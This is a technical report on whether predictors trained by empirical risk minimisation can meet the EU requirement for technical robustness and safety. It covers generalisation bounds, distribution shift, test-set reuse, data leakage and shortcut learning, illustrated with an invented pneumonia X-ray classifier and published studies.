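# Technical Robustness and Safety in Machine Learning: How Reliably Predictors Trained by Empirical Risk Minimisation Work

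## What does the requirement ask of a trained predictor?

Technical robustness and safety is one of seven requirements for trustworthy artificial intelligence that a European expert group set out in 2019. A system that meets it works as intended, keeps working in less than ideal conditions, withstands attempts to break it, and does limited damage when it does fail.

The group wrote the requirement for all kinds of AI. Most AI systems now use machine learning, in which a computer fits a predictor to examples instead of following decision rules written by a programmer. The usual method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the predictor with the lowest average error on the examples from a set of candidates. ERM therefore optimises an average over past cases, while the requirement concerns future cases, including some that are unusual and a few that are designed to cause errors.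 Whether a predictor chosen by ERM can meet the requirement is partly a mathematical question, and answering it requires some notation.

### Empirical risk minimisation, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants software to read chest X-rays and report whether the patient has pneumonia. The example is invented, including every figure given for it in this report. The definitions follow *Engineering Trustworthy AI* (Pfau and Jung, 2025), a guide for developers that connects ERM to the European requirements.

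The computer stores an X-ray as a list of numbers, the features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, each giving the brightness of one pixel. The label $y$ is the answer the software should give: 1 for pneumonia, 0 for none. A hypothesis $h$ is any rule that turns features into a prediction, $\hat{y} = h(x)$. Before training, the developer fixes a model class $\mathcal{H}$, the set of hypotheses available in training. For a neural network of a given design, $\mathcal{H}$ contains one hypothesis for every setting of the network's weights, its adjustable numbers.

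Choosing among so many candidates takes a measure of how bad a prediction is. A loss function $\ell((x,y),h)$ assigns a number to what $h$ predicts on one example. The simplest is the 0/1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The hospital cares about patients it has not seen yet, so suppose that every patient, past or future, comes from one probability distribution $p(x,y)$ over images and diagnoses. The risk of a hypothesis is its expected loss under that distribution:

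$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\ell((x,y),h)\big]$$

With the 0/1 loss, $R(h)$ is the probability of a wrong answer for the next patient. Nobody knows $p$, so nobody can compute $R$. But the hospital does have a training set $D$ of $m$ images with confirmed diagnoses, and on these it can compute the average loss, or empirical risk:

$$\hat{R}(h \mid D) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} \ell\big((x^{(r)},y^{(r)}),h\big)$$

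ERM returns the hypothesis that makes this average as small as possible:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \hat{R}(h \mid D)$$

Methods as different as linear regression and deep learning fit this formula; they differ in what the developer chooses for the data, the model class and the loss. (There is a practical wrinkle. The 0/1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 and gives a training algorithm no hint about which way to adjust the weights, so developers usually minimise a smooth substitute and count the errors afterwards.)

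The empirical risk of $\hat{h}$ tends to be lower than its true risk, because training picked $\hat{h}$ for doing well on the training images. The difference $R(\hat{h}) - \hat{R}(\hat{h} \mid D)$ is the generalisation gap. To estimate the risk without this bias, developers hold some images back from training and test on them. Suppose the invented classifier gets 200 of 10,000 held-back images wrong, an error rate of 2%. It errs on 90 of the 9,000 images from the hospital's old scanner (1%) and on 110 of the 1,000 from a new scanner (11%).

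### One distribution or two

The step from training images to future patients relied on the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption, which says that all examples, past and future, are independent draws from one fixed distribution $p$. This assumption fails if the archive holds ten images of the same patient, because those images are not independent and carry less information than ten images of ten people. It also fails if the hospital buys new equipment, because the distribution then changes.

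The source distribution is the one the training data came from, and the target distribution is the one the data comes from when the model is in use. Under the i.i.d. assumption they are the same. Any difference between them is called a distribution shift, and there are several types of shift, which need different remedies.

In the X-ray example, the overall error rate can change a lot even though the network's weights stay the same. Let $q$ be the share of patients who go through the new scanner, and suppose that the error rate for each scanner stays fixed. The overall error is then 1% plus $q$ times 10 percentage points. This gives 2% at $q = 0.1$ (the mix in the test set), 6% at $q = 0.5$, and 11% once the hospital has scrapped the old scanner.

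Pfau and Jung consider the assumption realistic, in many applications, only for data from a sufficiently short period. They advise continually measuring the error on current data and retraining on a fresh set when the measurements show that this is necessary. The error rate in a system's documentation therefore describes the period in which it was measured and may not hold later.

### What the expert group wrote

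The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body appointed by the European Commission, wrote the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). According to the Commission's page on the guidelines, the group presented them on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and sets out seven requirements for it. The second is technical robustness and safety.

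The group wrote that developers should take a preventive approach to risk so that systems "reliably behave as intended while minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm". This should also hold when a system's surroundings change or when people or other machines act against it. PANELFIT, a European project on the law and ethics of information technology, quotes the passage on its page *Technical robustness and safety* and lists the four parts into which the group divided the requirement.

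*Resilience to attack and security* concerns deliberate interference. An attacker might plant mislabelled X-rays in the training set, or alter a single image so that the classifier gets it wrong.

*Fallback plan and general safety* concerns what happens when something goes wrong. The group's examples are switching from a statistical procedure to a rule-based one and asking for a human operator. In the hospital, a radiologist would read the image.

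*Accuracy* is the ability to predict correctly. When a system cannot avoid occasional errors, the group wanted it to indicate how likely they are, which requires much more than a low error rate.

*Reliability and reproducibility* covers two properties. A system is reliable if it works properly across a range of inputs and situations, and reproducible if it behaves the same way when somebody repeats an experiment under the same conditions.

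The group set no thresholds for any of these. Its later checklist, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (July 2020), moved fallback plans out of the safety heading and grouped them with reliability and reproducibility. Article 15 of the EU AI Act later made a version of the requirement binding for high-risk systems. This version applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, under the amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

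Training a deep network twice with the same data, model class and loss often produces a different $\hat{h}$, even though reproducibility looks like the easiest of these demands to meet. Training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, and the algorithm stops at whichever good solution it reaches. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, measured this variation in image classifiers and time-series forecasters. They ran 186 experiments 100 times each, for a total of 18,600 training runs. Between repetitions they changed only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's stream of pseudo-random choices.

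Among the image classifiers, a better average over the 100 runs did not correlate with a narrower spread. Among the forecasters the correlation was moderate, and these models also produced nearly three times as many runs that fell far below the rest. Coakley and Gundersen also cite earlier work by Pham and colleagues, who found that differences in hardware and software alone could shift overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. The second figure is more worrying for a hospital, because two training runs can have nearly the same overall accuracy and still differ greatly on one disease. A hospital that trains once and then freezes the weights can test the one model it has. The variation matters most at retraining, when the new model may have weaknesses that the old one lacked.

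### The requirement as a perturbed minimisation

None of the four parts is in a form that a developer could compute. In Recital 27 of the EU AI Act, the legislators asked for a translation of the group's principles, where possible, into the design and use of AI models. Pfau and Jung offer one for ERM. Since the data, the model class and the loss fully specify the minimisation, they treat whatever goes wrong as a change to one or more of the three. A tilde marks the changed version. The perturbed triple $(\tilde{D}, \tilde{\mathcal{H}}, \tilde{\ell})$ may be any member of an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, a list of the disturbances that the developer wants to be ready for. Training on the perturbed triple gives

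$$\tilde{h} = \arg\min_{h \in \tilde{\mathcal{H}}} \frac{1}{|\tilde{D}|} \sum_{(x,y)\in \tilde{D}} \tilde{\ell}\big((x,y),h\big)$$

where $|\tilde{D}|$ is the number of examples in the perturbed data. Robustness is then a matter of distance: the less $\tilde{h}$ differs from $\hat{h}$, for every disturbance in $\mathcal{U}$, the more robust the training.

A faulty detector could perturb the data by adding noise to some of the hospital's training images. A software update could perturb the model class by changing the network's architecture, so that training chooses from a different set of candidates.

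Perturbations of the loss are less obvious. The 0/1 loss counts a missed pneumonia and a false alarm equally. Suppose that training has narrowed the choice to two candidates (these figures are invented too). On 1,000 training images, candidate A misses 8 cases of pneumonia and raises 12 false alarms, while candidate B misses 2 and raises 28. Under the 0/1 loss, training returns A, which makes 20 errors to B's 30. If we instead weight a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the same candidates on the same images have totals of 92 for A and 48 for B, and training returns B.

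"Distance" still needs a definition. In the preprint of the same work, Pfau and Jung (2024) point out that different choices of uncertainty set and of deviation lead to different measures of robustness. One can compare the lowest average loss that each minimisation reaches, using tools from convex optimisation theory, or treat training as a statistical estimate of the model's parameters and measure how far the estimate moves. Neither suits a neural network especially well. Shuffling a network's internal units, along with their connections, changes the list of weights a great deal without changing any prediction. For the hospital, the natural measure would be the share of X-rays on which the two classifiers disagree.

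A small distance is desirable even if nobody tampers with anything, because the training set is a random sample and another month's patients would have produced a different one. Pfau and Jung therefore suggest viewing $D$ itself as a perturbed version of the distribution $p$. If training produces much the same classifier from any such sample, the classifier depends more on the disease and the imaging than on which patients happened to be in the archive. Learning theory supports this by showing that algorithms whose output changes little when the training set changes slightly also tend to do well on new data.

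However, stability is useful only when the risk is also low. Software that reports "no pneumonia" for everybody would give the same output under any perturbation of the data. Pfau and Jung similarly observe that if a classifier's answer must never change within a fixed distance of any possible image, the classifier has to give every image the same answer.

The translation also fits some failures better than others. Pfau and Jung list changes in the data distribution among the data problems. But when the hospital scraps its old scanner after training, $D$, $\mathcal{H}$ and $\ell$ stay the same, so the classifier does not change, yet its error rises from 2% to 11%. To fit this case into the formula, one has to read $\tilde{D}$ as the training set that the hospital would have collected under the new conditions. The distance then measures how far the present classifier is from the one that would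 have been trained on $\tilde{D}$. That is useful to know, but it is a different quantity from the damage a faulty detector does to training. The fallback plan has no place in the formula, since it concerns what the hospital does with a prediction and not how the predictor was trained.

### What people mean by "reliable"

Somebody who calls the X-ray classifier reliable may mean that it is usually right, that it still performs well when conditions change, or that little harm follows when it is wrong. People often do not distinguish these meanings in everyday speech, and the expert group's text does not entirely distinguish them either.

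Average accuracy is the risk on the source distribution, which ERM targets directly. It is the easiest of the three to report, but to an engineer it falls well short of a reliability claim. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) hold that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence, which is no longer valid if those conditions change materially. They consider average benchmark accuracy a measure of capability only. By their standard, the hospital should not say that its classifier is 98% accurate. It could say that the classifier gave the wrong diagnosis on 1% of 9,000 test images from the old scanner, and that this claim does not extend to any other scanner.

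Performance under changed conditions is the risk on a target distribution, or on a range of them, and a single average cannot reveal it. Suppose a second classifier errs on 2% of the images from each scanner. It has the same test score as the first, but after the switch to the new machine it still errs on 2% of images, while the first errs on 11%. The second classifier therefore seems clearly the better one to buy.

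Which classifier is better depends on how conditions will change and on whether the hospital knows where its software is weak. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, observe that accuracy alone does not distinguish a system that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The first classifier's failures are fairly predictable, so while both scanners are running, the hospital can send every new-scanner image to a radiologist and leave the rest to the software, which then makes 90 errors on 9,000 images. The rival would make 180 on the same images.

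The question of harm comes from safety engineering, where risk instead means the probability of a failure times its severity. Rabanser and colleagues base their safety score for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) on that product. An accuracy figure counts a harmless formatting slip and the deletion of a database as one failure each, while the product also accounts for how severe each failure is.

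In principle, ERM could account for harm. If the loss for each error equalled the damage it does, $R(h)$ would be the expected damage, and measuring harm would amount to measuring average accuracy with a better loss. Candidates A and B above were a small step in that direction. But the loss depends only on the image, the true diagnosis and the hypothesis, while the damage from a missed pneumonia also depends on whether a doctor looks at the image later that day and whether the patient comes back when the fever rises. Even if the loss measured damage perfectly, a rare catastrophe can have little effect on an average over thousands of harmless cases. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. For that reason they keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as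 a breach of a hard constraint.

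## What does a good test score guarantee?

Average accuracy is the sense of "reliable" that is best suited to mathematical analysis. If images of future patients come from the same distribution as the test images, a test score gives firm bounds on the risk, regardless of how the classifier works internally. All the proofs below rely on this i.i.d. assumption, except one that covers running text.

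### The held-out test set

The invented classifier got 200 of 10,000 held-back images wrong. Each test image is like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability $R(h)$. The observed share of errors, $\hat{R}_{\text{test}}(h)$, should therefore be close to $R(h)$ unless the draw was unlucky. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the probability of bad luck of any given size. For $n$ independent test images, a loss between 0 and 1 and a margin $t$,

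$$\Pr\big(|\hat{R}_{\text{test}}(h) - R(h)| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $t$ gives the margin of a 95% interval, $t = \sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$. With 10,000 images the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so the risk lies between 0.6% and 3.4%. Halving the margin would take four times as many images.

This margin is wider than it needs to be. Hoeffding's inequality also has to hold for a classifier that is wrong half the time, and the error count of such a classifier varies most from one test set to the next. Near 2% the count varies much less, and the binomial distribution gives the exact amount. If the true risk is $p$, the probability of $k$ or fewer errors is

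$$\mathrm{Bin}(k,n,p) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval excludes any $p$ for which a count of 200 or less, or a count of 200 or more, would have a probability below 2.5%. It runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses the one-sided version when only an upper limit is needed, and notes that no tighter bound can exist.

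The same calculation works for each scanner separately. For the new scanner, with 110 errors on 1,000 images, the interval runs from about 9% to 13%. It is wider because there are fewer images and because the estimate varies more when the error rate is higher.

The 95% means that if many hospitals tested their classifiers this way, about 19 in 20 of their intervals would contain the true risk. This holds only if the test images are independent and nobody changed the classifier after seeing them. Suppose the 10,000 images came from 1,000 patients with ten images each, and the classifier got either all ten of a patient's images right or all ten wrong. The hospital would then effectively have 20 errors in 1,000 trials, and the exact interval would widen to 1.2% to 3.1%. Even with independent images, the guarantee covers only an average over patients, and proving that a failure is extremely rare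 takes far more data than this.

### Bounds from the training set alone

Images held back for testing are images lost to training, so it would be useful to bound the risk from the training error. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly, because ERM chose $\hat{h}$ for doing well on those very images. The simplest repair is to cover every candidate at once. For one fixed hypothesis, the probability that its risk exceeds its empirical risk by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. The probability that this happens to at least one of $|\mathcal{H}|$ hypotheses is at most $|\mathcal{H}|$ times as large (the union bound). Setting that product equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ gives the bound from which Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, start. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the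 class satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h \mid D) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Since this holds for every candidate, it holds for whichever one training returns.

Now take a small network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, and 100,000 training images. The class has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ members, so $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ is about 22 million, and the square root comes to 10.5. The bound therefore allows a generalisation gap of 1,050 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%. The hospital would need 11 million X-rays to bring the bound down to even 100 points.

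Many model classes are infinite in theory, so Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the number of hypotheses with a measure of flexibility. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can do this for three points that are not all on one line, but not for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. If the VC dimension is $d$, the gap is roughly of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, up to a logarithmic factor. This works well for small models, but for deep networks it fails in much the same way as counting weights. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) quotes a bound proportional to depth times width over $\sqrt{m}$. For a network with 5 layers of 1,024 units and 60,000 examples, that ratio is about 21, before any constants.

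Better algebra would not make these bounds much tighter. Nagarajan and Kolter cite a finding by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues that large networks can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly. If the labels are coin flips, a hypothesis that memorises them has an empirical risk of zero and a true risk of 50%. Any bound that holds for the whole class and for every distribution has to allow for that case.

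### Stability

One response is to study the training algorithm instead of the class, as Bousquet and Elisseeff did in *Stability and Generalization* (2002). Nagarajan and Kolter trace the interest in stability to methods such as $k$-nearest neighbours, which labels an image by a vote among the most similar training images. It often predicts well even though its VC dimension is infinite.

An algorithm has uniform stability $\beta$ if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any input by at most $\beta$. For losses between 0 and 1, Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

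$$R(\hat{h}) \le \hat{R}(\hat{h} \mid D) + 2\beta + (4m\beta + 1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The size of the model does not appear in the bound, which depends on how fast $\beta$ falls as the training set grows. With 100,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on the gap is about 2 points if $\beta = 1/m$ and about 490 points if $\beta = 1/\sqrt{m}$. Linear models with a penalty on large weights can reach the $1/m$ rate.

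Stability is harder to guarantee for deep networks, again because of memorisation. If a network can memorise one mislabelled X-ray, then removing that X-ray from the training set can reverse the network's prediction on it, and $\beta$ is close to 1. This holds even if most removals hardly matter, because $\beta$ is defined by the worst training set and the worst input.

### Description length and PAC-Bayes

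The calculation with a million weights counted all 32 million bits of the network's storage. Suppose that after training somebody finds a 10,000-bit description from which a computer can rebuild the classifier, using a code fixed in advance. There are only $2^{10{,}000}$ such descriptions, so with 100,000 images the gap allowed by the union bound falls from 1,050 percentage points to about 19.

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") generalise this idea. Before seeing the data, the developer spreads a total probability of 1 over the hypotheses. This is the prior $P$, and it need not be true in any sense. Training then yields a second distribution $Q$, concentrated on hypotheses that fit the data. In the form that Bazinet and colleagues give, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

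$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)] \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat{R}(h \mid D)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}[\ln (Q(h)/P(h))]$ measures how far training has moved from the prior. If the prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in its description, and $Q$ puts all its probability on one hypothesis, the divergence is essentially the length of that hypothesis's description, and this gives the compression bound again. If $Q$ covers many sets of weights that work about equally well, the divergence is smaller, because there is no need to specify which of them training found.

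To get short descriptions, Lotfi and colleagues write the weights as $\theta = \theta_0 + Pw$, where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $P$ here is a fixed random matrix, and $w$ is a much shorter list of numbers than $\theta$. Training adjusts only $w$. They then round the entries of $w$ to a few learned levels and encode the more frequent levels in fewer bits. A random seed is enough to rebuild $\theta_0$ and $P$, so the description consists of little more than the rounded $w$.

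### How tight the bounds are

The first bounds of this kind for practical image classifiers were barely below the trivial level. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) bounded the error at 96.5% on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, where random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time. The paper calls its bounds "far from tight" and says a better one would need a network with 10% training error and 30% test error, compressed to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the smallest size then possible. The union bound would then guarantee an error of at most about 36%.

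Four years later, Lotfi and colleagues lowered the ImageNet bound to 93.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they reached 58.2%. When they fitted the prior to part of the training data and computed the bound on the rest, the bounds fell to 40.9% for ImageNet and 16.6% for CIFAR-10. However, they found that testing the fitted prior on the remaining data, with Hoeffding's inequality, gave bounds about as good, so most of the improvement came from holding data back.

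Bazinet and colleagues obtain bounds much closer to the measured error, and their bounds apply to ordinary, uncompressed networks. They train a second, simpler model whose risk they can bound, and count how often the two models disagree on fresh inputs. If the original network is wrong on an input, either the simpler model is wrong too or the two disagree. The risk of the original is therefore at most the risk of the simpler model plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, which would suit a hospital with many X-rays but few confirmed diagnoses.

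Bazinet and colleagues' best error bound on the MNIST handwritten digits was 1.79%, for a network with a test error of 0.50%. On CIFAR-10 it was 17.36%, against a test error of 5.84%. Bounds computed from the size of the same networks' weights were hundreds of millions of per cent on MNIST and about $10^{21}$ per cent on CIFAR-10. But the best bounds came from simpler models trained on a random part of the data and tested on the remaining labelled examples. When the researchers compressed the simpler model instead, the CIFAR-10 bound was 35.06%.

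Language models have one advantage here because they are trained on so much text. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, at the point in training when each had processed about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter. At 3 bits per parameter, describing the model takes about 0.15 bits per token. Consecutive tokens are not independent, so they replaced Hoeffding's inequality with one for sequences, which also gives a tighter bound when the loss varies little.

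For a typical case, the calculated gap is at most 1.8 nats per token, which added to a training loss of about 2 gives a bound of about 3.8. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to giving the right next token a probability of about 14%, and 3.8 nats to about 2%. Blind guessing among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 11 nats, so the bound is informative, though still far above the measured loss. It improves as the models grow. Strictly, it holds for a rounded and smoothed copy of the model, and only for predicting the next token in contexts taken from the training text, so it doesn't guarantee the quality of a whole answer.

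In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bounded the share of tasks a model solves, which is closer to what users care about. They further trained language models with billions of parameters on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The original model is fixed beforehand, so only the change to its weights counts towards the description, provided that the original had not already been trained on those tasks (benchmark contamination is a known problem with language models). They first trained a model in the usual way, then trained a student to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, in the extreme case only one.

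The resulting guarantees were within 6–11% of the measured accuracy and 9–51% above the accuracy of the original models. The compressed students kept 84–97% of the performance of standard fine-tuning. A developer who ships the uncompressed model for its extra accuracy loses the guarantee.

A test set still gives the hospital a more precise estimate of the risk than a description of the classifier would. If the hospital has 110,000 labelled X-rays, it can train on 100,000 and use the other 10,000 to estimate the risk to within about 0.3 points. Even if the classifier had a 10,000-bit description, relying on that instead would leave a gap of 19 points.

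### Do the bounds explain why networks work?

Much of the work on these bounds also aims to explain why large networks predict well at all. Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the usual method of proof, uniform convergence, may be unable to do that. A uniform convergence proof shows that, with high probability, the empirical risk is close to the true risk for all hypotheses in a class at once. They first noticed that several published bounds, based on the size of the weights, increased as the test error fell. In one set of experiments on MNIST, ten times as much training data cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds grew almost fivefold.

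They then constructed a case in which the method has to fail. Each input has a few signal coordinates that reveal the label, plus coordinates of random noise that far outnumber the training examples. After one step of gradient descent, the classifier's score for an input is the sum of a signal part and a noise part. The signal part always adds 4 in favour of the right answer. On a training example, the noise part adds about 32 more, because the weights include that example's own noise. On a new example, the noise is unrelated to the weights and adds roughly zero, so the total stays near 4, the answer is still right, and the classifier has almost no generalisation gap.

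Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the noise part to −32 and the total to −28, so the classifier gets the entire reversed set wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed set is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform bound has to hold for every hypothesis in the class on nearly all probable training sets, including this classifier on the reversed set, where its empirical risk is 100% and its true risk is almost zero. So the bound cannot be much below 100%. This remains true even if the class is reduced to the classifiers that training returns, all of which are accurate.

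Nagarajan and Kolter also trained a neural network on an artificial task and found the same pattern, and they show that it affects PAC-Bayes bounds too. Their result covers only bounds on both sides of the empirical risk, the kind existing techniques produce, and it does not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit penalties on the weights. In their example, a classifier with the noise weights set to zero has a good bound, but they prove that no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original classifier. The disagreement method of Bazinet and colleagues could, because it compares the two classifiers on fresh data.

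Even a fairly tight bound may explain little about why a network generalises. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, analysed the components of the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues and found that the description length hardly changed as the training set grew, on MNIST and the harder CIFAR-10. Most of the bound was the training error of the compressed network, which was large even though the original network fits its training data almost perfectly. They conclude that the bound arguably reflects the compression scheme more than whatever makes the original network generalise. This seems a fair objection to using the bound as an explanation, but it does not affect the bound's validity.

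Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, measure compression without compressing the network. They train a model on the first block of data, record its loss in predicting the labels of the next block, add that block to the training data and repeat. They then subtract the final model's loss on all the data from the total of the recorded losses, which gives the extra loss incurred because the model had to learn. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this extra loss tracked the generalisation gap with correlations above 0.9. They also prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected extra loss is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. This makes it more plausible that compression has something to do with generalisation, although a strong correlation on two related image sets doesn't show that one causes the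 other.

### Reusing the test set

The test-set interval holds for a classifier chosen before anyone looked at the test images, but developers usually test a variant, look at the score, change something and test again. Suppose the supplier of the invented classifier wrote down 1,000 variants in advance, tested them all on the 10,000 images and kept the best. By the union bound, the 95% Hoeffding margin would grow only from 1.4 to 2.3 points. Now suppose the supplier instead designs each variant using earlier results, and learns from each test only whether the new variant beat the best so far. The 1,000 results can come out in $2^{1000}$ ways, each leading to a different series of variants. The union bound has to cover all of these series, so the margin grows to 19 points.

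If only 20 of the 1,000 variants were improvements and the supplier ignored the rest, far fewer series are possible and the margin is about 7 points. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Blum and Hardt used this kind of argument to explain why benchmarks hold up better than theory suggests. The paper's own explanation is that models are similar. When two models make mostly the same mistakes, trying both offers few extra chances of a lucky score.

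By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as possible, and tested models from that decade on them. Accuracy fell by 3–15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11–14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could not explain this drop, because the exact 95% margin of error for 10,000 images is at most one point.

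Reuse of the old test sets, the obvious explanation for the drop, did little measurable harm. If it were to blame, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had the most opportunity to adapt to those sets. They lost the least, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level. A small difference in how people selected the images, which the researchers had tried hard to avoid, had lowered accuracy by more than ten points.

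### Leakage

A test score can also be wrong because of data leakage, which occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model during training, or when the model is tested with information it will not have in use. At the hospital, X-rays of the same patient might end up in both the training and the test set, so that the classifier scores well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. If the software also reads the patient's record, a prescription for antibiotics would reveal a diagnosis that a doctor had already made. Leakage does not widen the exact binomial interval around the score, so the interval can be narrow and still miss the model's true performance in use.

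Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed published research in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* and found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Their later table, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, was last updated in May 2024 and lists 648 affected papers in 30 fields. Two radiology reviews in the table found problems in 16 of 62 papers and 39 of 50, and a review of legal prediction found them in 156 of 171.

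These figures do not give an error rate for machine learning as a whole, because the table includes only reviews that found errors. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, the two researchers guess that the total is a vast underestimate and suspect that medical fields dominate the list because medicine checks its published work more carefully.

Correcting the leak can remove the whole result. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four prominent papers on predicting civil wars that had all reported that complex machine-learning models beat the decades-old statistical method of logistic regression. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Another used variables that stood in for the outcome. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression in any of the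 four. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, so Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to fill in a form explaining, step by step, why no leakage could have occurred.

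## Does a higher test score mean better behaviour on new data?

A hospital choosing between two classifiers will probably buy the one with the higher test score. If the test was sound, that classifier very likely has the lower risk on the source distribution. Whether it also does better on a different target distribution depends on which image features it uses, which the score does not measure.

### Why ERM learns shortcuts

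ERM tends to use any feature that lowers the average training loss. Under the source distribution, the most accurate prediction depends on $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given everything in the image, so a feature is useful unless it adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide. The training loss doesn't depend on whether the feature has anything to do with the disease or will still predict it next year. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions of use.

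Suppose the appearance of the lungs in some X-rays gives even odds of pneumonia (all figures here are invented). Staff use portable scanners for patients too ill to walk, and these print a small "P" in the corner of the image. Among the uncertain X-rays, the P appears on 60% of those with pneumonia and 20% of those without. A classifier that uses only the lungs gets half of these X-rays wrong. One that predicts pneumonia only when there is a P misses 40% of the pneumonia cases and raises a false alarm on 20% of the others, so its error rate is 30%. ERM therefore favours using the P, which also lowers the error rate on a test set from the same hospital.

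At another hospital, the P might appear on 50% of the pneumonia cases and 30% of the others. The shortcut's error rate there is 40%, which is still better than guessing. If a hospital uses portable scanners for everybody, the error rate is 50%, no better than guessing. If it uses them mainly for routine checks on healthy people, so that the original percentages are reversed, the error rate is 70%.

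*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they considered cancerous, perhaps using information not in the photograph. The most accurate classifier for such photographs has to use the ink, and more photographs of the same kind would not change that.

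### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether neural networks that read chest X-rays work at hospitals they were not trained on. The study used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers put all of each NIH or Mount Sinai patient's images in either the training set or the test set, and used the Indiana images only for testing.

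The AUC is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The AUC of 0.931 on the combined images was misleading. The same network reached 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. It did better on the combined set because many of the pairs it had to rank there consisted of a sick patient at Mount Sinai and a healthy one at the NIH, and a network can rank such a pair correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking the combined images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

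To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the pneumonia rate at 5% in every group but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
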